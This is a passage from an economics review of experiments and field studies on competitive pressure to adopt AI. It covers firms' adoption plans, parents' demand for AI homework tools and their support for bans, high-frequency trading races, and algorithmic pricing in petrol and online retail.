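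Roughly half of the uninformed firms planned to use AI by 2027, yet on average they expected only 19% of similar firms to be using either AI or robots. A belief that most similar firms were using these technologies therefore can't explain many of those plans.

The Italian data also show that a correlation can be misleading. Among uninformed firms, those that expected more of their rivals to adopt were more likely to plan to use predictive AI, generative AI and robots. But when the experiment randomly changed firms' expectations, only their plans to use robots clearly changed.

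### From a changed belief to a reaction slope

The 6.7-point increase is the effect of reading a message, so it depends on how many managers paid attention. On average, firms gave the message a weight of about a quarter and their earlier guess about three quarters. A manager who had guessed 10% and then read 50% would have revised the guess to about 20%. The reaction slope is the effect of the changed expectation itself, and Cullen and colleagues estimated it in two stages.

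For each percentage point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals' adoption, reading the message raised its forecast of their adoption in 2027 by 0.34 points and its own probability of planning to use robots by 0.24 points. Dividing the second effect by the first gives an estimated slope of 0.704. This means that a firm that expects ten more in every hundred rivals to adopt is about seven percentage points more likely to plan on using robots.

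About 95% of the respondents could go back and change their original guess after seeing the answer, and some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's original guess from characteristics such as its exports and current technology, using only data from uninformed firms. Using predictions adds noise, which probably makes the estimated effects smaller than the true ones.

The method also assumes that the message changed firms' plans only by changing what they expected of their rivals. It gives most weight to firms that were badly wrong about their rivals and then changed their minds, and well-informed firms might respond differently.

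In Cooper and John's model, a tipping point requires a slope of at least one. The estimate for robots is 0.704, although its 95% confidence interval (0.31 to 1.10) includes one. A slope below one can still amplify a change. If a subsidy persuaded an extra 10% of firms to buy robots, at the estimated slope another 7% would follow, then another 5%, and so on until the total increase reached 34% of firms. This calculation assumes that firms notice what their rivals do, but the same study found that they mostly don't.

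### Domestic and foreign rivals

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran a similar experiment in late 2025, but about AI alone. They used a survey of non-financial firms of all sizes that the ECB conducts with the European Commission, mainly by telephone. Of the 5,067 firms in that round, 3,316 in twelve EU countries answered all the key questions. More than half of the firms in the experiment had fewer than 15 employees.

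Each firm guessed how many similar firms had invested in AI in its own country, and how many had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The interviewer then told a random half of the firms both figures, as estimated from an earlier round of the survey. These estimates were sometimes rough. On average, each domestic figure was based on answers from 56 firms, but at least one was based on only three.

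Firms again guessed too low, by 14 points for domestic rivals and 7 points for foreign ones. Their guesses were hardly higher in countries with a lot of AI investment. In every country, firms believed AI investment was more common in the three large economies than at home, which was often untrue.

Informed firms expected to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next twelve months, compared with 8.33% among uninformed firms. To find out whether domestic or foreign rivals mattered more, Baumann and colleagues compared firms that had made different mistakes about the two groups. For example, a firm might have guessed correctly about domestic rivals but far too low about foreign ones, so only the foreign figure was news to it. For every point by which a firm had underestimated domestic rivals, the message raised its planned AI share by 0.14 points. Underestimating foreign rivals made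 practically no difference.

The two-stage method converts these results into a slope of 0.570 for domestic rivals and −0.224 for foreign ones, though the latter is not statistically different from zero. The table shows the main estimates from both studies, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the firm planned | Whose adoption it expected | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
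|---|---|---|---|
| Using robots (Italy) | Similar Italian firms | 0.704 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Using predictive AI (Italy) | Similar Italian firms | 0.020 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Using generative AI (Italy) | Similar Italian firms | 0.066 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
| Share of investment going to AI (EU) | Domestic rivals | 0.570 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| Share of investment going to AI (EU) | Foreign rivals | −0.224 | −0.53 to 0.09 |
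| Investing in AI at all (EU) | Domestic rivals | 0.544 | −0.22 to 1.31 |

The figures of 0.704 and 0.570 measure different things. The Italian slope concerns whether a firm adopts robots, while the EU slope concerns how much of its investment budget goes to AI. The Italian definition is closer to the usual meaning of a reaction slope. The nearest EU equivalent, in the last row, concerns whether a firm invests in AI at all, and that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

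The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither found a clear effect of rivals' behaviour on whether a firm adopts AI, though neither could rule out a sizeable one. The EU study found a clear effect on how much firms planned to spend on AI, an outcome the Italian experiment didn't test. About three quarters of the EU firms already planned to invest in AI, so news about rivals may have mainly encouraged them to invest more.

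### Fear of falling behind and learning that the technology works

Firms may follow their rivals because they fear losing customers, which both teams call the competition channel, or because rivals' adoption suggests that AI is useful, which they call the learning channel. The difference affects whether the pressure is a problem, because a firm that learns something true about AI makes a better decision, while one that adopts only to avoid falling behind may be joining a rat race.

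Competition could even make a firm less likely to adopt AI when its rivals do. In the insurers' Cournot game, Alder's delegation left Birch with fewer policies on which to save money, so Birch gained less from following. Baumann and colleagues rule this out in their theoretical model, where rivals' investment never makes a firm's own investment less worthwhile. A positive slope in the data shows only that the reasons to follow outweigh any reasons to hold back, and learning could be strong enough to hide a competitive effect that discourages adoption.

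Domestic rivals' adoption of AI influenced firms but foreign rivals' adoption did not, which suggests that firms were responding mainly to competition rather than learning from others. An Irish builder rarely loses customers to an Italian one, but could learn from it whether AI produces reliable cost estimates. If learning were the main channel, foreign adoption should have had some influence. The evidence isn't decisive, because wages, regulations and the quality of AI in the local language differ between countries, so a manager may reasonably think that only domestic firms provide a useful example.

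The Italian results for robots also fit competition slightly better than learning. Firms have used robots for decades, so news that rivals use them should reveal less about their value than similar news about AI. Yet firms responded clearly only to the news about robots. Cullen and colleagues think rivals' choices are a clearer signal when a technology is mature, which could be true under either explanation.

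Both teams also compared markets with different degrees of concentration, measured by an index that is higher when a few firms make most of the sales. Their reasoning was that a monopolist has no rivals to fear but can still learn from other firms, so the competition channel should be stronger in less concentrated markets. The results point in opposite directions:

- In Italy, the slope for robots was 0.567 in less concentrated sectors and 0.734 in more concentrated ones.
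- In the EU, the slope for the AI share of investment was 0.803 in less concentrated markets and 0.418 in more concentrated ones.

Cullen and colleagues inferred that learning must play some part, because firms responded even in concentrated sectors. Baumann and colleagues took their results as suggestive evidence for competition. But in both studies, the difference between the two groups is smaller than its standard error, so neither is good evidence that concentration matters.

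The EU comparison has a further weakness. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that in less concentrated markets, the message didn't shift beliefs about domestic and foreign rivals separately enough for a reliable estimate. The slope for foreign rivals was −0.458 in those markets and −0.042 in more concentrated ones, but the domestic and foreign slopes add up to 0.35 and 0.38, respectively. So a firm that came to expect one point more investment from each group of rivals would have responded almost identically in either kind of market. Much of the apparent difference may come from the difficulty of separating the effects of the two beliefs.

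The same happens when Baumann and colleagues divide firms by sales. The domestic slope is 0.835 for smaller firms and 0.430 for larger ones, but the combined slopes are nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.34. In Italy, too, the slope was steeper for firms with a small market share (0.929) than for firms with a large one (0.358), but this difference isn't statistically significant either. Even a reliable difference would be ambiguous, because small firms may face fiercer competition but may also have more to learn from others.

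Concentration is also a doubtful measure of competitive pressure. A market with only two insurers, Alder and Birch, is highly concentrated, yet Alder's delegation cost Birch 144 of its 400 in profit. In a market with a hundred insurers, one rival's decision might hardly affect Birch. Pressure disappears when there is only one firm, but it need not fall steadily as a market becomes more concentrated.

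### Lower prices and higher hopes in Germany

A better way to separate the two channels is to give firms different kinds of information. Menkhoff (2024), in *Firms' AI Adoption*, registered such an experiment in May 2024. The plan was to divide about 6,000 firms in the following month's German business survey into three groups. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and firms in the third would learn how common AI was in their own industry.

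*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity, but no less uncertain about it. Among firms whose survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, it also made them more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This is the strongest evidence in the three experiments that information changes what firms do as well as what they say. But it applies to only some of the firms, and Menkhoff links the change to beliefs about productivity, so it supports learning as the explanation more than fear of rivals.

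News about competitors' use of AI also led firms that already used it to cut their prices, and made firms that didn't yet use it more optimistic about their business.

The price cuts are the clearest sign of competition in any of the experiments. A firm that already uses AI knows from experience what the technology can do, so it has less to learn about that from other firms' adoption. But it may learn that its advantage is smaller than it thought, which could lead it to cut its price. In the earlier example of price competition between the insurers, Alder's best price is 52 if it has delegated and believes that Birch still uses human reviewers. When both firms know that both have delegated, each charges 48. Each of Alder's customers then saves 4, and Alder earns 4 less per policy.

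In that example, customers gain exactly what insurers lose, because the number of policies is fixed. If lower prices also attracted new customers, customers' gain would normally exceed the firms' loss. The harm to the firms that cut their prices is therefore a pecuniary externality, which by itself is no reason to intervene. There would be a reason if firms could afford lower prices only by checking their work less carefully and customers couldn't tell.

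The optimism of firms without AI is harder to reconcile with the usual account of pressure, because firms that reacted mainly with fear should have expected worse business. One explanation is that they took their competitors' adoption as a sign that AI works and expected to benefit from it themselves. They may have been wrong, since Birch could feel encouraged by the news about Alder and still lose customers.

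Surveys without an experiment have found mixed results on prices. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of Italian firms, found that those using AI expected smaller increases in their own prices. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports the opposite for intensive users in the euro area, whose expected selling prices were about 0.85 percentage points higher than those of non-users. This could be because their products are better or because they can pass on costs more easily. Firms that use AI differ from other firms in many ways, so these comparisons can't show whether AI caused the differences in expected prices.

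### Plans, purchases and human judgement

The Italian and EU results concern intentions, which firms can state without acting on them. A manager may feel awkward about naming a low figure after hearing an interviewer say that competitors are investing more than expected. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since it should have affected answers about AI as much as answers about robots. The difference between domestic and foreign rivals in the EU study also suggests otherwise, since awkwardness should have affected both. Even sincere plans can fail, though, when costs rise or a bank refuses a loan.

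Follow-up data could show whether the firms carried out their plans. Cullen et al. (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered plans to survey the Italian firms again about twelve months after the experiment and to analyse administrative records such as employment data. The February 2026 version of their paper still contains only the original survey. They filed the registration after analysing those first answers, so it doesn't reduce the concern that they tested three technologies and may have found an effect for one, robots, by chance. The two-stage estimate for robots is strong enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the follow-up will be a better test. The registration for the EU experiment, *Innovation Across Borders*, mentions a second survey and a link to company accounts only as possibilities.

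None of the three experiments measured delegation. The Italian survey distinguished between experimental, limited and extensive use, but a firm could use AI extensively while a person approved every decision. The clearest Italian result is about robots, which often replace manual work without affecting managers' decisions. In the EU survey, 70% of firms used AI in some way, but only 9% used it significantly. The most common reason they gave was to improve core processes (28%), while 12% named lower staff costs. A firm that raises the AI share of its investment from 8% to 10% could be buying software that decides on its own or a tool that helps employees decide.

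This leaves a gap in the argument that competition will push people out of decisions. To fill it, researchers would have to tell insurers how many of their rivals let AI settle claims without review, then check how many claims the insurers' own staff still read. The response could be weaker than it was for AI spending, because a firm that removes review takes on the risk of errors, or stronger, because the savings on staff may be larger.

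The slopes also don't show whether firms adopt too much or too little. Both teams think firms may under-invest because they don't know how many of their rivals use AI, and they suggest that governments publicise adoption rates as a cheap addition to subsidies. This makes sense if firms are missing out on a useful technology. In a contest like the one for the employer's insurance contract, publicity would lead more firms to spend money on overtaking each other. Neither team surveyed customers or asked managers whether they would prefer every firm to hold back, a question that researchers have put to parents about AI in schoolwork.

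## Experiments on parents' demand for AI and support for a ban

Parents who worry that AI will weaken their child's thinking may still provide it if the rest of the class has it. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports eight online experiments on this dilemma with parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. In the two main experiments, 1,992 parents bid for an AI subscription for their child's schoolwork, then said whether they would prefer that no student could use AI.

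### What a purchase leaves out

Buying a product shows that you would rather have it than go without while others have it, but not that you are glad it exists. For most products the difference doesn't matter, because someone without a dishwasher loses nothing when the neighbours buy one. But if a product's use harms those who go without it, it can make sense to buy it even if you wish nobody had it.

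In the model that Bursztyn and colleagues use, parents care about how their child compares with classmates now and about the skills the child will have later. When other teenagers use AI, a child without it falls behind, while a child with it falls behind less. Using AI also erodes the child's later skills. With invented dollar values, where X is the share of other teenagers who use AI, a parent's payoff could be:

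- v(0, X) = 100 − 50X if the child doesn't use AI.
- v(1, X) = 90 − 20X if the child does, before paying for it. (AI adds 10 through better marks but takes away 20 in later skills.)

Suppose AI costs 10 and 80% of other teenagers use it. A parent who refuses to buy it ends up with 60, and a parent who buys it ends up with 74 − 10 = 64, so buying is better. But that parent would have had 100 if no teenager used AI, and would give up as much as 36 for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues say that a parent is in an AI rat race when two conditions hold, with p as the price:

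- v(1, X) − v(0, X) ≥ p, so the parent is willing to buy.
- v(0, 0) − v(1, X) + p ≥ 0, so the parent would still prefer that nobody had AI.

Researchers have to ask parents whether they would prefer a world without AI, because sales data can show only whether parents are willing to buy it.

This example is a coordination failure, although Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If fewer than two thirds of other teenagers use AI, the parent does better by refusing, so parents who all agreed to refuse would have no reason to break the agreement. Some of the study's evidence fits this reading. In a prisoner's dilemma, parents would let their child use AI even if the child's peers didn't, but in a smaller experiment with 200 parents, most said they would not.

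### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

The idea of comparing a purchase with a preference for a product's disappearance comes from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and some students could receive real offers based on their answers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarise the results for current users:

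| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit if all other participants are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone taking part, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who value the platform's existence negatively | 60% | 46% |

The $55 in the top row overstates how much each user benefits from TikTok over four weeks, because the average user would also pay $24 for TikTok to disappear from campus. The two figures imply that a user who quit alone would be about $79 worse off than if everyone quit. Most of the $55 is therefore the value of escaping a harm that other users cause.

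The students had some reason to take the collective offer seriously. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues promised to carry it out if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, according to an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even more negatively. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results, because only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, which gives them a commercial interest in the finding.

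### Bids that rose with other teenagers' use

The parents bid for three months of Claude Pro, a general AI plan with no special restrictions for students. The subscription normally cost $60. Each parent wrote down the most they would give up in cash for it. The researchers picked one in every hundred parents and drew a random cash amount for each of them. Those who had bid more than their cash amount got the subscription, and the others picked got the cash.

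Under these rules, parents do best by bidding exactly what the plan is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $25 to a parent. If they bid $40 and the draw is $30, they get the $25 plan instead of $30. If they bid $10 and the draw is $15, they get $15 instead of the $25 plan. A bid of $25 avoids both mistakes. But the rules are hard to grasp, and only 49.9% of parents passed the comprehension question that let them continue.

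Each parent made four bids, for situations in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Only the bid for the situation closest to the real share could count. In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, bids rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use. The average bid rose from about $17 at 20% use to about $28 at 80%, an increase of more than 60%. A bid measures what a parent expects to gain from adopting the plan, so the increase is direct evidence of strategic complementarity.

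Parents who see four percentages in a row may guess that the researchers expect their bids to rise. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each of 186 parents saw only one percentage. The average bid was 45% higher at 80% ($26.02) than at 20% ($17.98), which is a smaller increase than when parents saw all four percentages, but still large.

The financial incentives were weaker than they look. An earlier version of the study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), notes that more than 70% of teenagers used AI in every region in the data except South Dakota. Bids for the 20% and 40% situations therefore almost never counted, although parents didn't know this and considered each situation fairly likely. The researchers also had no way to give subscriptions as gifts, so winners received $60 and a link to the website. A parent who foresaw this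 would have bid $60 whatever share of other teenagers used AI, which would have hidden the effect of other teenagers' use.

The bids don't show how many parents would adopt AI. Nearly all the teenagers in the study had already used AI, and most families had access to a free version, so parents were bidding for an upgrade. Even at 80% use, the average bid was less than half the plan's usual price. Bisaha (2026) reports in *A handful of American households pay for AI* that only 3% of American households pay for AI for personal use. The $1.83 is therefore not a reaction slope and isn't comparable to the slopes for firms.

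### What changed when parents read about a risk

Before bidding, all the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while people are using it. A random half also read that high school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning without it. This warning came from Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' study of almost 1,000 students in Turkey, in which maths scores fell by 17%.

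To test whether parents believed the warning, the researchers asked them to guess the result of a different study, about undergraduates' critical thinking, and paid $1 for a close guess. Parents who had read the warning lowered their estimates of AI's effect on skills by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations, relative to other parents. On average, they went from expecting improvement to expecting harm. Some may simply have repeated a number they had just read.

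Reading the warning hardly changed parents' bids. Parents who read it bid $0.36 less on average than those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval from $2.55 less to $1.83 more. But 57% of the parents who read it said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of those who hadn't.

Christopher Roth, one of the researchers, says in ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) that information about risks "does not affect" parents' willingness to pay. Their other experiments don't fully support this:

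- The second main experiment left out the sentence about AI's benefits. The warning then lowered bids by $4.22, almost a fifth. It also weakened the response to other teenagers' use, from $2.09 to $1.41 per ten points.
- A later experiment added a policy report's conclusion that the risks of AI in education may outweigh its benefits. This also lowered the average bid.
- A repeat of the first experiment with 410 parents, each of whom saw only one level of use, again found almost no effect.

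Information can therefore reduce parents' demand, at least when the warning is stronger or parents don't read about the benefits at the same time. Parents who received the information still responded to other teenagers' use in all of these experiments.

The unchanged bids in the first experiment are also a slight puzzle for the rat-race explanation. In the example above, a parent who learns that the later skills lost to AI are worth 25, not 20, should lower their bid from 14 to 9. The formal model in Bursztyn and colleagues' earlier version allows for an offsetting effect, because skills may be worth less to a child when other children have lost theirs too. The two effects could cancel out, but there is no reason they should. A simpler explanation is that these teenagers could already use free AI, so refusing the paid plan would do little to protect them.

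### Pressure or a sign of quality

Parents might also bid more because they take other families' use of AI as a sign that it is good. In that case, news of wider use should improve their opinion of it and reduce their support for a ban.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether parents' demand for AI and support for a ban depend on how many teenagers use it. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was almost the same in both groups. They then told 674 other parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, with both figures drawn from real survey samples. Parents told 80% rated Claude Pro 0.18 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was about three percentage points lower, but chance could easily explain both differences. They also didn't consider AI skills more important for their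 child's future than parents told 40% did.

Bursztyn and colleagues' claim that these tests rule out learning about quality as the explanation is too strong. The news changed parents' beliefs about how many teenagers use AI by only 15 percentage points, while the situations in the bidding differed by 60. If opinions changed in proportion, a 60-point difference would raise the rating by 0.7, or by as much as 2.2 at the upper end of the confidence interval. The steady support for a ban doesn't clearly favour the rat-race explanation either. In the example above, a ban is worth 10 to the parent when 20% of teenagers use AI and 36 when 80% do, so support should grow as AI spreads, though learning could have hidden that growth.

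The parents' own explanations are more direct evidence. In the first experiment, 458 parents, or 46%, preferred that no student use AI but let their own teenager use it at least occasionally. When the researchers asked these parents why, 20% of them, or about 9% of all parents in the experiment, gave answers about social pressure, the most common type of answer. One parent wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." Bursztyn and colleagues regard the 9% as a lower bound because short written answers are an imprecise measure. But they defined social pressure broadly enough to include a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use something so common.

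Many of the other answers involved no conflict between belief and behaviour. About a quarter of the 458 parents allowed AI only outside schoolwork or with restrictions, and 11% said they didn't or couldn't control their child's use.

### Whether wanting a ban shows a loss

Among parents who hadn't read the warning, 56% did not want a ban. The majority in favour appeared only after parents read about one harmful result, so the value of that majority as evidence depends on whether the result applies to how teenagers normally use AI. The warning didn't mention that Bastani and colleagues also tested an AI tutor that guided students without giving them the answers, and found little or no later harm.

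A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If 57 parents would each pay $10 for a ban and 43 would each pay $30 to prevent one, the ban would do more harm than good, measured by willingness to pay. Unlike the students in the social media study, the parents didn't give dollar amounts.

The students were also asked simply whether they would prefer a world without each platform, and their answers didn't always match the values they had stated. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on its existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The Instagram figures were 46% and 57%. The parents' answers could be off by a similar amount in either direction. In a separate survey that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. Owners can already skip a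 model, so some may have agreed without considering what they would lose.

Some parents may support a ban because it would raise their own child's rank in the class. A student who excels without AI loses an advantage when everyone has it, and a ban would restore that advantage while leaving classmates worse off. Support for a ban would then reflect a conflict between families rather than a shared loss, much as Alder and Birch might vote for a ban on discounts. Parents are still better judges than the insurers, because the product is meant to help their children.

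The question also left out a middle option, since parents could choose only between current AI use and a return to the way students learned before AI. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about specific products, 56% supported banning Photomath, which solves maths problems for students, but only 39% supported banning Khanmigo, which tutors them. Bids for both products rose about equally with other teenagers' use, so the pressure to keep up was similar. This comparison is the closest the experiments come to separating delegation, as with Photomath, from the use of a tool, as with Khanmigo.

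Parents may have doubted that their schools could offer anything in between. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that teacher training, guidance and school policies had not kept up with the use of AI. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* suggests that many parents would welcome such guidance.

Parents were also answering for their children, and may care more about marks than the children do. Hale (2026) reports in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* that students also feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. This suggests that students feel the conflict too, though it doesn't show that they want the same restrictions as parents.

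The parents were all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they were unusually familiar with AI. In the first experiment, 94.5% used AI tools themselves. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) reports from nationally representative surveys that both parents' use of AI and their encouragement of their children's use rise with income. Support for a ban could therefore be higher or lower among American parents as a whole, and poorer parents may see a ban partly as a way to stop richer children from getting further ahead.

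A stronger test would offer parents the kind of choice the students had, with a payment that depends on whether a whole school goes without AI for a term. Researchers may soon be able to study real restrictions too, since some of the largest American school districts are adopting policies to pause AI in schools, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). Researchers could ask parents in those districts whether they still want the pause after living with it, and check whether students' skills improve.

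## Data from markets and firms that have already automated

The experiments with firms and parents measured plans and bids, but some markets automated long enough ago for economists to measure the results, including who lost money to whom. In share trading and petrol retailing, software now makes decisions without a person approving each one, which is full delegation. Much of that software follows simple rules and would hardly count as AI today, but it can put the same pressure on competitors. Studies of ordinary firms cover far more businesses, but most of these studies record only whether a firm uses AI.

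### Share trading

In the 1990s, people still handled most financial trades, but computers now handle almost all of them. Firms called market makers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap, known as the spread, is their income and a cost to investors.

Exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this rule makes a race for speed inevitable. If the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, market makers' quotes for related shares and funds are out of date. The market makers rush to cancel those quotes, while other firms rush to trade at the old prices, a practice traders call sniping. Everyone has seen the same news, but a sniper makes a profit if its order arrives before the cancellation.

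Suppose that five equally fast firms compete, and that an out-of-date quote is worth £2 to whoever reaches it first:

1. The firm that posted the quote tries to cancel it, and the other four try to snipe it. Each arrives first a fifth of the time.
2. Each sniper earns £0.40 per race on average, and the market maker loses £1.60.
3. A fast firm will post quotes only if this pays as well as sniping does, so the spread has to bring in £2.00 per race.
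4. Investors pay the £2.00, and each of the five firms ends up with £0.40. The firms can spend all of it on faster equipment without any of them getting ahead.

Budish and colleagues found that competition in this market raised the speed a firm needed to capture easy profits, but didn't make the opportunities smaller or less frequent. Competition normally shrinks such profits.

Economists struggled to measure the total cost of high-frequency trading races because ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so a race looks like any other trade. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used a legal request to obtain every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. There were an average of 537 races per day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares,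 or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange processed it first.

The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Investors pay a spread of a little over £30 on every £100,000 they trade outside races, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping accounts for about £5 of it. Removing the races would therefore cut the cost of trading by about 17%. Their estimates imply that races in share markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year.

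Most firms did not respond by joining the race. Six firms won 82% of the races, while firms outside this group posted 58% of the quotes taken in races. In the example, a slow market maker loses the full £2 every time but earns £2 from the spread, so it breaks even and investors bear the cost. Being fast is also worth less when more firms are fast, since a sixth equally fast firm would reduce what each earns from £0.40 to £0.33. Firms' decisions to join are therefore strategic substitutes, which may be one reason so few firms dominate.

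The race closely resembles the insurers' contest for an employer's contract, but the automation that preceded it looks more like the beneficial cost cut. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The waste comes from computers competing with each other, and an exchange could remove it by processing orders in batches, without bringing people back.

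Part of what firms spend on speed is a transfer to exchanges rather than waste, because exchanges charge for fast connections. *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, an economic model of competition between exchanges, finds that exchanges profit from these sales, which gives them a reason to keep the race for speed going.

The London data are now more than a decade old, and researchers rarely get access to failed orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading in Chicago, treats races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive within microseconds of each other, but cannot confirm this from the exchange's public feed. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined traders who exploit price differences on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, the typical delay between the two halves of one common type of trade fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, while the profit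 from each sequence of trades declined. Competition seems to have raised the required speed and reduced the reward.

### Petrol stations that adopt pricing software

Automated pricing can benefit competing firms at their customers' expense. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied this in Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not have to disclose whether they used it. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed sharply within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

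Adopters may have had better managers or faced different local conditions. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that adopted as a guide to whether its head office was promoting the software, since a head office's decision shouldn't depend on the circumstances of one station. A 2021 draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reports what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices:

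- A station with no competitor in its postcode saw no significant change after adopting.
- In markets with two stations, the average margin stayed the same if only one adopted.
- If both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or roughly 38%. The average price rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, since Assad and colleagues estimated it at 28% in a 2020 draft. In the published version, they also report that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

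Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, and the more expensive station had become less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A price cut wins few customers if the other station follows within minutes, so neither has much reason to cut its price. Assad and colleagues infer that the software learned this from experience, though station managers could also have learned it. Better forecasting or lower costs are unlikely explanations, because margins rose only where all the competitors adopted.

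This case differs from both of the insurers' games. When only one station adopted, the average margin did not change, though one station may have gained while the other lost. The second station then stood to gain by adopting too, and both ended up earning more. Delegation was a strategic complement that benefited the firms at drivers' expense. Station owners would have no reason to complain of pressure or support a ban, so a survey of managers would miss the problem.

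heise online's *ADAC* reports that since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, although they may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) finds that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre around the time the rule took effect, though the effect faded and diesel margins did not change significantly. Pricing software can now follow a rival's price increase far less often, so the findings from 2016 to 2018 may no longer apply.

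### Why a competitor may prefer to stay slow

In online retail, one firm's automation can discourage others from copying it. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early each Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest firm, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more.

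We can apply their explanation to the two insurers that compete on price. When Alder and Birch both use human reviewers and set prices at the same time, each charges 60 and earns 400. Suppose Alder buys software that adjusts its price within the hour, while Birch sets its price once a week. Alder's most profitable price is always half of Birch's price plus 30. Birch now knows that Alder will match the direction of any price change, and will follow a cut before Birch gains many customers from it. Birch's best choice is to charge 70, and Alder responds with 65. Birch earns 450 and Alder earns 625, while their customers pay 275 more in total.

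If Birch bought equally fast software and the two set prices simultaneously, both would charge 60 again, and Birch would lose 50 by copying Alder. Brown and MacKay find the same in their general model, where a firm profits from being faster or slower than its rivals but not from matching them. Using a simulation fitted to actual prices and market shares, they estimate that the differences in speed raised average prices at the five sellers by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' gain by 4%. The sellers may also differ in ways unrelated to software, such as delivery times.

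The result changes if every firm's software reacts automatically to the others' prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can keep prices as high as an explicit cartel could. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, they find that a single fast firm can push prices up substantially even if its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude.

Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao, studies sellers that use algorithms both to set prices and to bid for advertising. Their data, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, cover nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon. Prices were lower where algorithmic pricing was common and shoppers considered few options before buying, probably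 because the algorithms avoid outbidding each other for advertising, which reduces sellers' costs. People may also be reluctant to hand over pricing. In the experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants who could choose whether to use an algorithm rarely colluded, partly because some overrode it or undercut those who relied on it.

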